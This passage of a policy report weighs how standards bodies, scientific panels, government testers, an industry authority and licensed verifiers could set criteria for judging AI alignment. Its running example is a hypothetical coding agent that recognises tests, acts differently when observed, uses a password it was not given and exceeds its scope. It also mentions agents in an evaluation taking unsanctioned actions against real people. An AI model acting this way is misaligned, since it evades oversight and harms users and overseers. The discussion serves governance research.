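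The committee's work on functional safety offers another substitute. A 2024 technical report, TR 5469, describes how to use AI in systems that protect people from machinery. The committee is developing it into TS 22440, a three-part specification. All three parts were still committee drafts in June. DIN's *Functional safety and AI systems* explains that the first part also covers using conventional technology to make an AI system safe. For example, an ordinary program might block any command that would reach the live database, whatever the coding agent's aims.

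### The testing series

The 42119 series sets out test methods, so it could in principle define how to measure alignment. Part 2, published in November 2025, adapts existing software testing standards to AI, and testers use it to choose techniques according to the risks. Part 3, on verification and validation, had reached its final ballot by June. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) describes its focus as "strong evidence that AI systems behave as intended", which is close to a definition of alignment. But SGS sells testing services, and the official scope is more modest. According to ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), the document gives guidance on approaches such as formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Developers would still have to specify the behaviour they intended and decide how much evidence was enough.

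Parts 7 and 8 had only been registered as projects. Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Part 8, which Singapore proposed, will cover systems that turn written prompts into text, including chatbots and code generators. The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, describes current assessment methods as fragmented and inconsistent. It lists risks such as invented facts, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data, but not deception.

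The proposal also expressly leaves out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. Two developers could therefore both follow the document while one tests 100 prompts and the other three million. If neither saw a failure, the first could claim a failure rate below about 3%, and the second below one in a million. There is good reason not to fix a single number, because the right number depends on how rare a failure the tester needs to rule out. But the committee could require testers to state the upper limit on the failure rate that their sample supports.

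### Work by ETSI, IEEE, NIST and the ITU

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI. The standard covers attacks on models, such as tampering with their training data, and doesn't define how a model should behave when nobody has attacked it.

IEEE has a standard on bias, 7003, and is drafting P3419, which according to Roberts and Ziosi will set criteria for evaluating large language models. P3419 could become a useful test-method standard, but an evaluation of general performance wouldn't necessarily show how a model behaves when it isn't being observed.

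In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary process document that lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The April draft of the profile mentioned mis-specified goals and deceptive behavior by AI systems, but NIST left both out of the corresponding risk description in the final version. In January 2026, NIST's AI center asked the public how to secure AI agents and listed models that pursue misaligned objectives among the threats. This is an unusually direct official reference to misalignment, but a request for information sets no requirements. The next month, the center launched an initiative on agent standards, focused on security and on agents' ability to work together.

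The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is also starting work on agents. According to Compare the Cloud's *UN standards body opens a working group*, a new group planned to meet in Paris in November 2026 to develop common terms and designs for agents' identity and trust. With such standards, a website owner could find out whose agent was visiting, but an agent with a verified identity could still exceed its permissions.

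| Document | Status | What it covers | Does its title or scope name loss of control, deception or unintended goals? | Could a model that only appears aligned satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | How an organization manages AI | No | Yes; auditors assess the organization |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published 2023 | Guidance on managing risk | No | It has no test for a model to pass |
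| ISO/IEC 22989 | Published 2022; amendments in progress | Definitions | No, though it defines controllability | It has no test for a model to pass |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published 2024 | Observing an AI system and intervening in it | Control, but not deception or goals | Yes, if it obeys instructions |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 | Published 2024; successor in draft | AI in safety functions, and conventional safeguards around AI | No | Yes, though a safeguard could limit the harm |
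| ISO/IEC TS 42119, parts 2 and 3 | Part 2 published 2025; part 3 in final ballot in June 2026 | Choosing tests; verification and validation | No | Yes, if the chosen tests miss the fault |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119, parts 7 and 8 | Early drafting in June 2026 | Red teaming; assessing text generators | No | Probably, if testers don't provoke the fault |
| EN 18286 | Published 2026 | Quality management for high-risk AI | No | Yes; it applies to the provider |
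| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Protecting AI from attack | No | Yes |
| IEEE 7003 and P3419 | Published 2024; in draft | Bias; evaluating language models | No | Yes for 7003; too early to judge P3419 |
| NIST's framework and generative AI profile | Published 2023 and 2024 | Voluntary risk management | No | Yes; organizations set their own limits |

### How a committee agrees on a standard

The members of SC 42 are countries, which take part through national bodies such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. These bodies nominate the experts who write the draft standards, and later vote on the drafts. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries were due at the committee's meeting in Singapore in April.

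The experts first circulate a committee draft for comment. The draft goes to a wider vote once they reach consensus, which means that no important group still firmly opposes the text on a substantial point. A full international standard needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO (2026).

According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a standard usually takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. Schedules can also slip. *Opening Plenary Report* (Filip, 2024) lists two projects that had moved to a 36-month schedule, one from 24 months and one from 18. At the same meeting, over Britain's objection, SC 42 allowed nine more months, with a target of April 2027, for a document that only classifies AI methods and capabilities.

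Consensus helps when companies need to agree on the shape of a plug, because they all gain from a common answer. But an alignment criterion could keep one company's model off the market while its rivals' models passed. The ITU report warns that large technology companies already have disproportionate influence in committees, because civil-society groups, small companies and many poorer countries lack the money and time to take part. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public information about who proposes and drafts standards, so outsiders would struggle to check how much influence a developer had.

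### Why the European standards ran late

In May 2023, the European Commission asked the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards by April 2025 for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Their joint committee, JTC 21, had to start before legislators had agreed on the act, and the Commission later amended its request. The committee also couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard centers on an organization's own objectives, while the act protects people's health, safety and rights.

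By October 2025, the drafts were so late that CEN and CENELEC took measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls "exceptional". They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the key standards available by the end of 2026. The EU moved the legal deadline for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

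Speeding up the work could make it harder for outsiders to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had already complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission ensures that standards bodies are transparent and inclusive.

The first standard to come out was EN 18286, on quality management. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in this standard means compliance. The standard supports Article 17 of the act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for design, testing and validation, among other things.

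A company that follows a harmonized standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the EU AI Act, but only after the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives October 14, 2026, as the date EN 18286 entered into force as a harmonized standard.

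Developers of frontier models will have to wait much longer for their own standards. The act allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models, but its existing request covers high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission was waiting to test the voluntary code of practice before requesting them, and that the delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

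### What BSI's certificates cover

Companies are already selling AI assessments ahead of these standards. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and estimated that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. BSI, which both writes standards and sells assessments, launched three schemes on October 14, 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

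The first scheme covers high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely or recognize emotions. Assessors review the provider's technical documents and quality management, and sometimes the model and its data. BSI has not yet received the EU designation it needs to issue formal certificates under the AI Act, so for now the scheme helps companies prepare.

In the second scheme, BSI tests finished applications built on language models. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant, whether the language is toxic, and how well the application summarizes. The results reflect the company's prompts, data and safeguards as well as the model. But a coding agent could score well on all these measures and still use a password it wasn't supposed to have.

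BSI's third scheme assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular product. Companies that pass receive a certificate and may display the BSI Mark of Trust. The scheme is based on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, which both let the organization decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could earn the same mark with very different tolerance for misaligned behavior. In its marketing, BSI says 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organization had validated them. That trust would be misplaced if buyers took a risk management certificate as evidence that a product was aligned.

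### The case for writing process standards first

CEN-CENELEC describe EN 18286 as one of the first in a larger set of standards that will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. They argue that it turns regulation into usable engineering practice and gives companies legal certainty. Process and management standards also go out of date slowly. A law that required either SWE-bench benchmark would have needed amending because of the problems with both, but a rule that developers must record every test of a model would not. The records could later help researchers write better tests.

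DO-178C, the aviation software standard, partly supports this argument because it mostly governs how developers work. But it also specifies what they must check in the finished software, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the equivalent decisions to the developer.

A process standard would let an official reviewing the coding agent point out that the developer had no written procedure for validation, if that were the case. But if the developer had a procedure and followed it, the official would still have no way to decide whether 1,000 clean runs were enough.

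It is also unclear whether process standards lead to better models. Researchers could compare developers that hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates with those that don't, but Roberts and Ziosi report that no public datasets show who has adopted which standard.

The committees that write process standards may not be the right ones to write tests. Roberts and Ziosi argue that bodies such as ISO and IEC should concentrate on well-established problems and partner with newer organizations that can write detailed technical specifications faster. They base this on a case study of fairness. People disagree about what fairness requires, but researchers have published many statistical measures of it and courts can apply discrimination law. Alignment is also contested and has much less to build on, so their advice seems to apply to it even more strongly.

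## Whether scientific assessments could supply the criteria

Standards committees find it much easier to write a test once researchers agree on what it should measure. When researchers don't agree, governments sometimes appoint a scientific body to establish what is known. Some of these bodies only report their findings, while others also set limits that regulators can enforce. Since 2024, two international groups of scientists have begun publishing regular assessments of AI, and participants at a conference in Singapore have agreed on research priorities.

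### How the IPCC reports what scientists know

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies created in 1988, reviews published studies and does no research of its own. Its authors grade their confidence in each main finding on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. If they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms for it, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Governments approve the summary line by line, but the IPCC aims to inform policy without prescribing it.

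It was therefore governments that chose the targets in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which are to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In 2021, the IPCC estimated that people could emit 500 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 400 billion for a two-in-three chance. It left governments to decide which chance was good enough.

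### How a rat study became a limit on soft drinks

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which the UN's food and health agencies have run since 1956, goes further and tries to set an "acceptable daily intake" for each additive. This is the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk to health.

For the sweetener aspartame, the committee started from a two-year study in which rats ate 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day without apparent harm. In 1981, it divided that dose by 100. One factor of ten allowed for people being more sensitive than rats, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others:

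4,000 / (10 × 10) = 40 milligrams per kilogram per day

Governments agree on international food standards through the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which uses JECFA's figures to limit how much of an additive each kind of food may contain. The limit for aspartame in soft drinks is 600 milligrams per kilogram. An adult weighing 60 kilograms could drink about four liters a day at that strength without exceeding the acceptable intake. A child weighing 20 kilograms would reach it after about 1.3 liters.

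Codex standards are voluntary, but they gain force through a World Trade Organization agreement. If a country follows a Codex limit, trade judges presume it complies with the agreement. A country that wants a stricter limit has to justify it with a scientific assessment of the risk.

Even this system doesn't settle how much risk people should accept. In 1995, Codex adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, although JECFA had judged the residues safe. The European Union, which had already banned hormone-treated beef, lost a trade case over the ban in 1998 but kept the ban in place. The United States responded with tariffs on more than $100 million of European goods a year.

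### Three assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report is the longest-running scientific assessment of AI. The British government commissioned it, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The second edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

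The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members first met in March 2026 and published their findings four months later in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025. It lists problems that researchers from rival countries and companies all want solved.

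| | International AI Safety Report (February 2026) | UN panel's preliminary report (July 2026) | Singapore Consensus (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced it | More than 30 writers led by Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and organizations | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | More than 100 conference participants from 11 countries |
| Evaluation | Tests before release don't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world | Assessing whether AI works as intended is an "open challenge" | Better measurement is a research priority |
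| Loss of control | Current systems aren't capable enough to pose this risk, but they are improving | There are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems | Assessing the risk is a research priority |
| Safeguards | Improving, but users can still get around them | Oversight can't adequately handle models that hide their aims | Monitoring and intervention are research priorities |
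| Can it recommend criteria? | No, it makes no specific policy recommendations | No, it must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" | It can recommend research but has no authority over policy |

None of the three can do what JECFA does. The people who commissioned the International AI Safety Report intended this limit. Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the 2024 interim edition made no policy recommendations, "as requested".

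The three documents agree on much, but they are not independent. Bengio led the first, co-chairs the UN panel and helped organize the Singapore conference. The UN panel also cites his report for several of its findings.

The two 2026 assessments differ in emphasis on loss of control. Their positions are compatible, because a system might be too weak to escape human control even if nobody would know how to control a stronger one. But an official deciding about a model today could find the first reassuring and the second alarming.

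Unlike the IPCC, the UN panel doesn't grade its confidence in each finding. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University praised the experts for reaching a high degree of consensus so quickly. Requiring consensus makes the findings more credible but hides how divided the experts were about what they left out. A regulator might want to know about a requirement that 30 of the 40 members supported.

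### What regulators could do with a negative finding

A scientific body could help regulators without setting any limit, by stating that no current method establishes whether a model is aligned. The UN panel has nearly done so. It says that ensuring AI agents behave as intended, preventing them from deceiving evaluators and keeping them controllable are "unsolved problems".

Suppose the coding agent's developer claims that its tests have verified the agent's alignment. If an official rejects the claim, the developer's expert could disagree, and the official may have no expert to reply. The United Nations panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. But the official could cite the panel's finding on alignment, which comes from 40 scientists from 37 countries who don't work for the regulator.

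Food regulators have used negative findings in a similar way. JECFA once accepted a certain level of potassium bromate, which bakers used to treat flour. In 1992, after animal studies linked it to cancer, the committee withdrew that level and concluded that bakers should not use it. Many countries banned it, though American federal rules continued to allow it for decades.

Courts can also accept an assessment as grounds for a regulator's decision. In 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency relied heavily on assessments by the IPCC and two American scientific bodies when it found that greenhouse gases endanger public health. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012, but the agency moved to withdraw it in 2025, under a president who opposed climate regulation. An assessment therefore mainly helps regulators who want to act.

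A regulator who relied only on a general statement that nobody can verify alignment would in effect ban every frontier model. Narrower findings about particular kinds of evidence could be more useful to officials, and the UN panel has already produced one. It writes that the unit of evaluation "must be the deployed system", including the model, tools, environment and users. An official could cite this to reject a file in which the developer had tested the coding agent's underlying model but not the agent with its tools. The panel agreed on this necessary condition despite its mandate to avoid prescribing policy.

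### Disagreement, delay and missing data

One objection to relying on scientists is that they disagree about the risk itself. The first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, found that some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others considered it likely. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

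Climate scientists also disagreed for decades about how much warming carbon dioxide would cause. In 1979, an American panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and in 2013 the IPCC gave the same range. Governments could still adopt the Paris Agreement two years later because scientists agreed that more carbon dioxide would cause more warming. AI researchers who disagree about the risk of extinction can similarly agree that a particular test doesn't support a particular claim.

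Delay is a more serious problem. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 for a report that appeared in February 2026. By April, new models succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The UN panel puts the figure at 66.6% for the previous generation of models and 22.6% for a year earlier. JECFA doesn't have this problem. When it reviewed aspartame in 2023, it could keep its 1981 limit because aspartame was still the same chemical.

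Both groups of scientists are trying to publish more often. The International AI Safety Report issued an interim update in October 2025, arguing that a single annual report could not keep up, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The UN panel plans briefs on specific topics, although its next annual report is not due until May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Short updates should help most with facts about what models can do, which go out of date faster than findings about methods. For example, testing a coding agent's model without its tools will be as inadequate next year as it is now. Criteria based on findings about methods would therefore need fewer revisions.

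Scientists also can't assess evidence they haven't seen. The UN panel writes that government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share, so confidence in safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". JECFA also relies on companies' data, which can be poor. In 1975, the US Food and Drug Administration suspended its first approval of aspartame, partly because of doubts about the manufacturer's studies. But JECFA can decline to set an acceptable intake if the data are inadequate, which makes the additive harder to sell. The UN panel could publish a list of claims it couldn't check, but a developer would lose nothing by having its claims listed unless a regulator acted.

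The remaining objection is that scientists have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. The IPCC's carbon budgets suggest a way around this, because the IPCC reports what would follow from a target without recommending one. A scientific panel could likewise report how many clean test tasks a developer needs to support each possible limit on violations. The legislature would choose the limit, and the panel would stay within a mandate like the UN's.

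Governments would probably still try to influence the findings. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such scientific bodies need both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence. If governments had to approve each finding, they would be more likely to act on it, but a country could block one that threatened its companies. If a panel left governments out, they couldn't block its findings but would be less likely to act on them. The advisers to the International AI Safety Report included nominees from China, but the report's list of nominating countries omits the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

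### What scientists would have to agree on

The toxicologists who set the limit for aspartame had to agree on which study to use, which effects counted as harmful, and how large a safety margin to leave, but not on whether aspartame had ever harmed anyone. AI researchers can likewise write some criteria without a shared estimate of the danger or a complete definition of alignment.

Officials could make a piece of evidence compulsory if nearly all experts agreed that a claim can't stand without it. But experts can agree on the wording of a requirement and still apply it differently. They might all accept that a coding agent needs testing "with no sign of monitoring" but disagree about whether a particular set of tests meets that description. A panel could check for this by asking each member to independently judge the same ten files from real developers. Officials could use the requirement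 if the members mostly rejected the same files for the same reasons; otherwise, the wording would need more work.

A pass mark requires much more agreement. Researchers would need good evidence that agents with better scores commit fewer violations after release, and would have to choose a margin to allow for the difference between tests and real work. The margin could start as a convention. Two scientists at the Food and Drug Administration proposed the factor of 100 in 1954, with limited data, and toxicologists later studied how well it worked. They had reason to expect a fixed factor to be roughly right, because rats and people have similar organs and a smaller dose usually does less harm.

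AI researchers have no such reason. Suppose a panel applied the same factor to an agent that had completed three million test tasks without a violation. The tests alone would support a limit of one violation per million tasks, and the factor would relax that to one per 10,000. But the agent described earlier, which recognized every test, committed one violation per 1,000 tasks, ten times the relaxed limit. A larger factor would have covered that agent, but nobody knows how large a factor would cover the next one. Scientists could therefore name some evidence for regulators to require now, but they don't yet know enough to set a pass mark.

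## Whether government, industry or licensed private bodies should set the criteria

Even if scientists named the evidence every developer should supply, somebody would still have to write it into criteria and act when a developer fell short. The candidates are a government agency, a body run by the AI companies, and private organizations licensed by the government.

| | Government agency | Industry body | Licensed private verifiers |
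|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | High in a few small institutes | Highest, since members build the models | Uncertain, because few verifiers exist |
| Access to models | Voluntary unless a law compels it | Members can grant it | Depends on the contract or license |
| Independence | From companies, but not from politicians | Low, since members would probably fund it | Low if developers choose and pay them |
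| Legitimacy | Answers to elected officials | Answers to its members | Depends on the government that licenses them |
| Power to enforce | Fines and bans, if a law allows them | Expulsion, if members need to belong | Refusing a certificate, if developers need one |

### Government institutes that test models

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, describes the practices the institute thinks developers most urgently need. The institute hopes this work could later inform formal technical standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on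 their goodwill.

The institute's access to new models also depends on the American government. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on October 12 that the institute was testing the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

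AISI has relevant expertise, since it has published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. It has also had an accident in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during one of its cyber evaluations. A regulator that tests frontier models itself would therefore need to contain them as carefully as it expects developers to.

The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name fits a September executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISSI evaluates advanced models and has a role in testing them before release. In October, the administration was planning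 to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move might give them more influence over decisions about models but would also make them less independent of politicians.

After an executive order on June 2, 2026, the administration began negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, as Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. The White House has also talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for assessing cybersecurity risks, but Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the details. The framework asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. At 10,000 tasks a day, testers could give the coding agent 300,000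 tasks in those 30 days. If the agent never left its scope and never recognized a test, the results could support an upper limit of about one violation per 100,000 tasks.

CAISSI and two other federal agencies published ten voluntary practices on October 16 for handling incidents during training and evaluation. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An evaluator could count such incidents, so the definition is a useful start on a measure for the coding agent. But the agencies let the developer set the pass mark, because they recommend resuming work after an incident only if the company's senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

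### A regulator that sets the minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to give a federal regulator much more power. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), ARI complains that the administration is already "preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If ARI is right, this counts against step 5 of the argument, that regulators need to find a model unverified before they can hold it back. But a developer can't repair a model to meet an unspecified criterion, and the public can't tell whether the model was held back because of misalignment.

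Under ARI's plan, developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but the regulator would set minimum requirements for them. The plan covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each framework must address risks including misalignment and loss of control, and the developer must explain how it tests for these two risks and why those tests are sufficient.

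ARI separates two questions an examiner might ask: whether the developer followed its framework, and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers could eventually help with the first, but ARI would never let the government delegate the second. For alignment, nobody knows how to answer the second question. The blueprint makes the regulator responsible for the criterion but doesn't propose one.

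Two of ARI's proposed rules would be particularly hard to apply to alignment. The first requires each revision of the standards to keep at least the safety margin of the previous one, but nobody can yet compare the margins of two alignment tests. The second would halt development or deployment whenever the adequacy of a protection is in dispute. Experts could dispute the adequacy of any alignment test today, so under a strict reading of that rule, developers would bear a burden of proof they couldn't meet.

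### The companies' Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. He suggested that the body could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulator, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. He wanted tests of frontier models to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

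Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began working group meetings that month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the leading companies had to create a standards body even without the American government's support, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

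Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight but gave up on it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Their planned authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke them.

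None of these accounts mentions whether the body's remit covers alignment. Prothom Alo reports that the body would turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards, and the White House accord includes a promise to monitor whether systems follow human intentions, so alignment could be covered. The companies have the models, staff and records of past failures that an alignment standard would require. They were still discussing whether the body would test models itself. One reason for it to do so is that CAISSI may lack the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models, according to people involved in the plan.

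### Why self-regulation worked for brokers and nuclear plants

FINRA has powers that the companies' plan lacks. Nearly every American firm that sells securities to the public has to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. An AI company that left the new authority could keep selling its models unless a law or its customers required membership. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

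FINRA missed a large fraud despite its government backing. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received warnings from at least five sources about certificates of deposit sold by the financier Allen Stanford. Its staff doubted that the certificates were securities, and it had no authority over them if they weren't. The fraud reached about $7 billion before it collapsed in 2009. An AI body that tested only for dangerous capabilities could similarly treat signs of deception as someone else's responsibility.

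The American nuclear industry has a more admired self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities had founded it by December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all the utilities, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

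In 1980, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its supervision in those years, so the drop can't all be credited to INPO. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how the two reinforced each other. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

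Rees's title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any plant could close all of them. AI companies may have a similar incentive, since a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for everyone. But most utilities were regional monopolies that lost nothing by showing a neighbor how they worked. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would have to reveal valuable secrets. INPO's inspectors could also count shutdowns, leaks and radiation doses. Even so, both they and the commission's inspectors missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

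### Antitrust

Competitors who write rules together may use them to keep other companies out. For example, a standard might require developers to be able to withdraw a faulty model from every user. This is a sensible precaution, but a company that publishes its model's weights could not comply. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has described the AI companies' safety campaign as a moat, meaning that the cost of complying would keep competitors out. The commentary shares his suspicion.

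Companies that help set an industry's criteria can use them against competitors, as happened with the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In the early 1970s, an executive of McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low, sat on the ASME subcommittee responsible for those devices. He helped draft a question to the subcommittee, and its chairman replied with a letter that cast doubt on a design sold by a small rival, Hydrolevel. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed the letter to customers. In 1982, the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, although ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

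Since 2004, federal antitrust law has treated standards bodies more leniently if they follow open and balanced procedures, but the protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. Brokers have another defense, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the SEC's supervision protected some of their joint rules from antitrust suits. By giving up on federal oversight, the AI companies may have lost a similar defense as well as a means of enforcement. They would run the greatest risk if they agreed to delay releases, since that would restrict what customers could buy. A shared method for testing whether an agent stays within its scope would be much easier to defend, especially if small developers and outside researchers helped write it.

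### Referees that developers would hire

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. She first proposed them for AI with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could revoke a regulator's license if its clients failed to meet those outcomes.

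Lawmakers have adopted parts of this idea. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, describes several versions:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut's pilot program may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
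- California's SB 813 would have shielded a developer from some lawsuits if it met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general.

According to the essay, written in August, SB 813 failed in the 2026 session, but similar bills will probably follow. A related California bill, AB 1405, provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct.

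Under SB 813's approach, other people bear the losses from a mistaken certificate. If the coding agent deleted a customer's database, the customer might be unable to recover damages because a private body had certified the developer.

The essay objects mainly to letting developers choose their verifier. In these proposals, developers would typically select and pay the organization that certifies them, so a strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends letting developers choose, on the grounds that it avoids the problems of government licensing. Cato adds that the FTC could punish companies that broke their public commitments under the White House accord. That would deter false promises, but it wouldn't deter developers from choosing a lenient verifier.

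Good experimental evidence supports the objection. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial with 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

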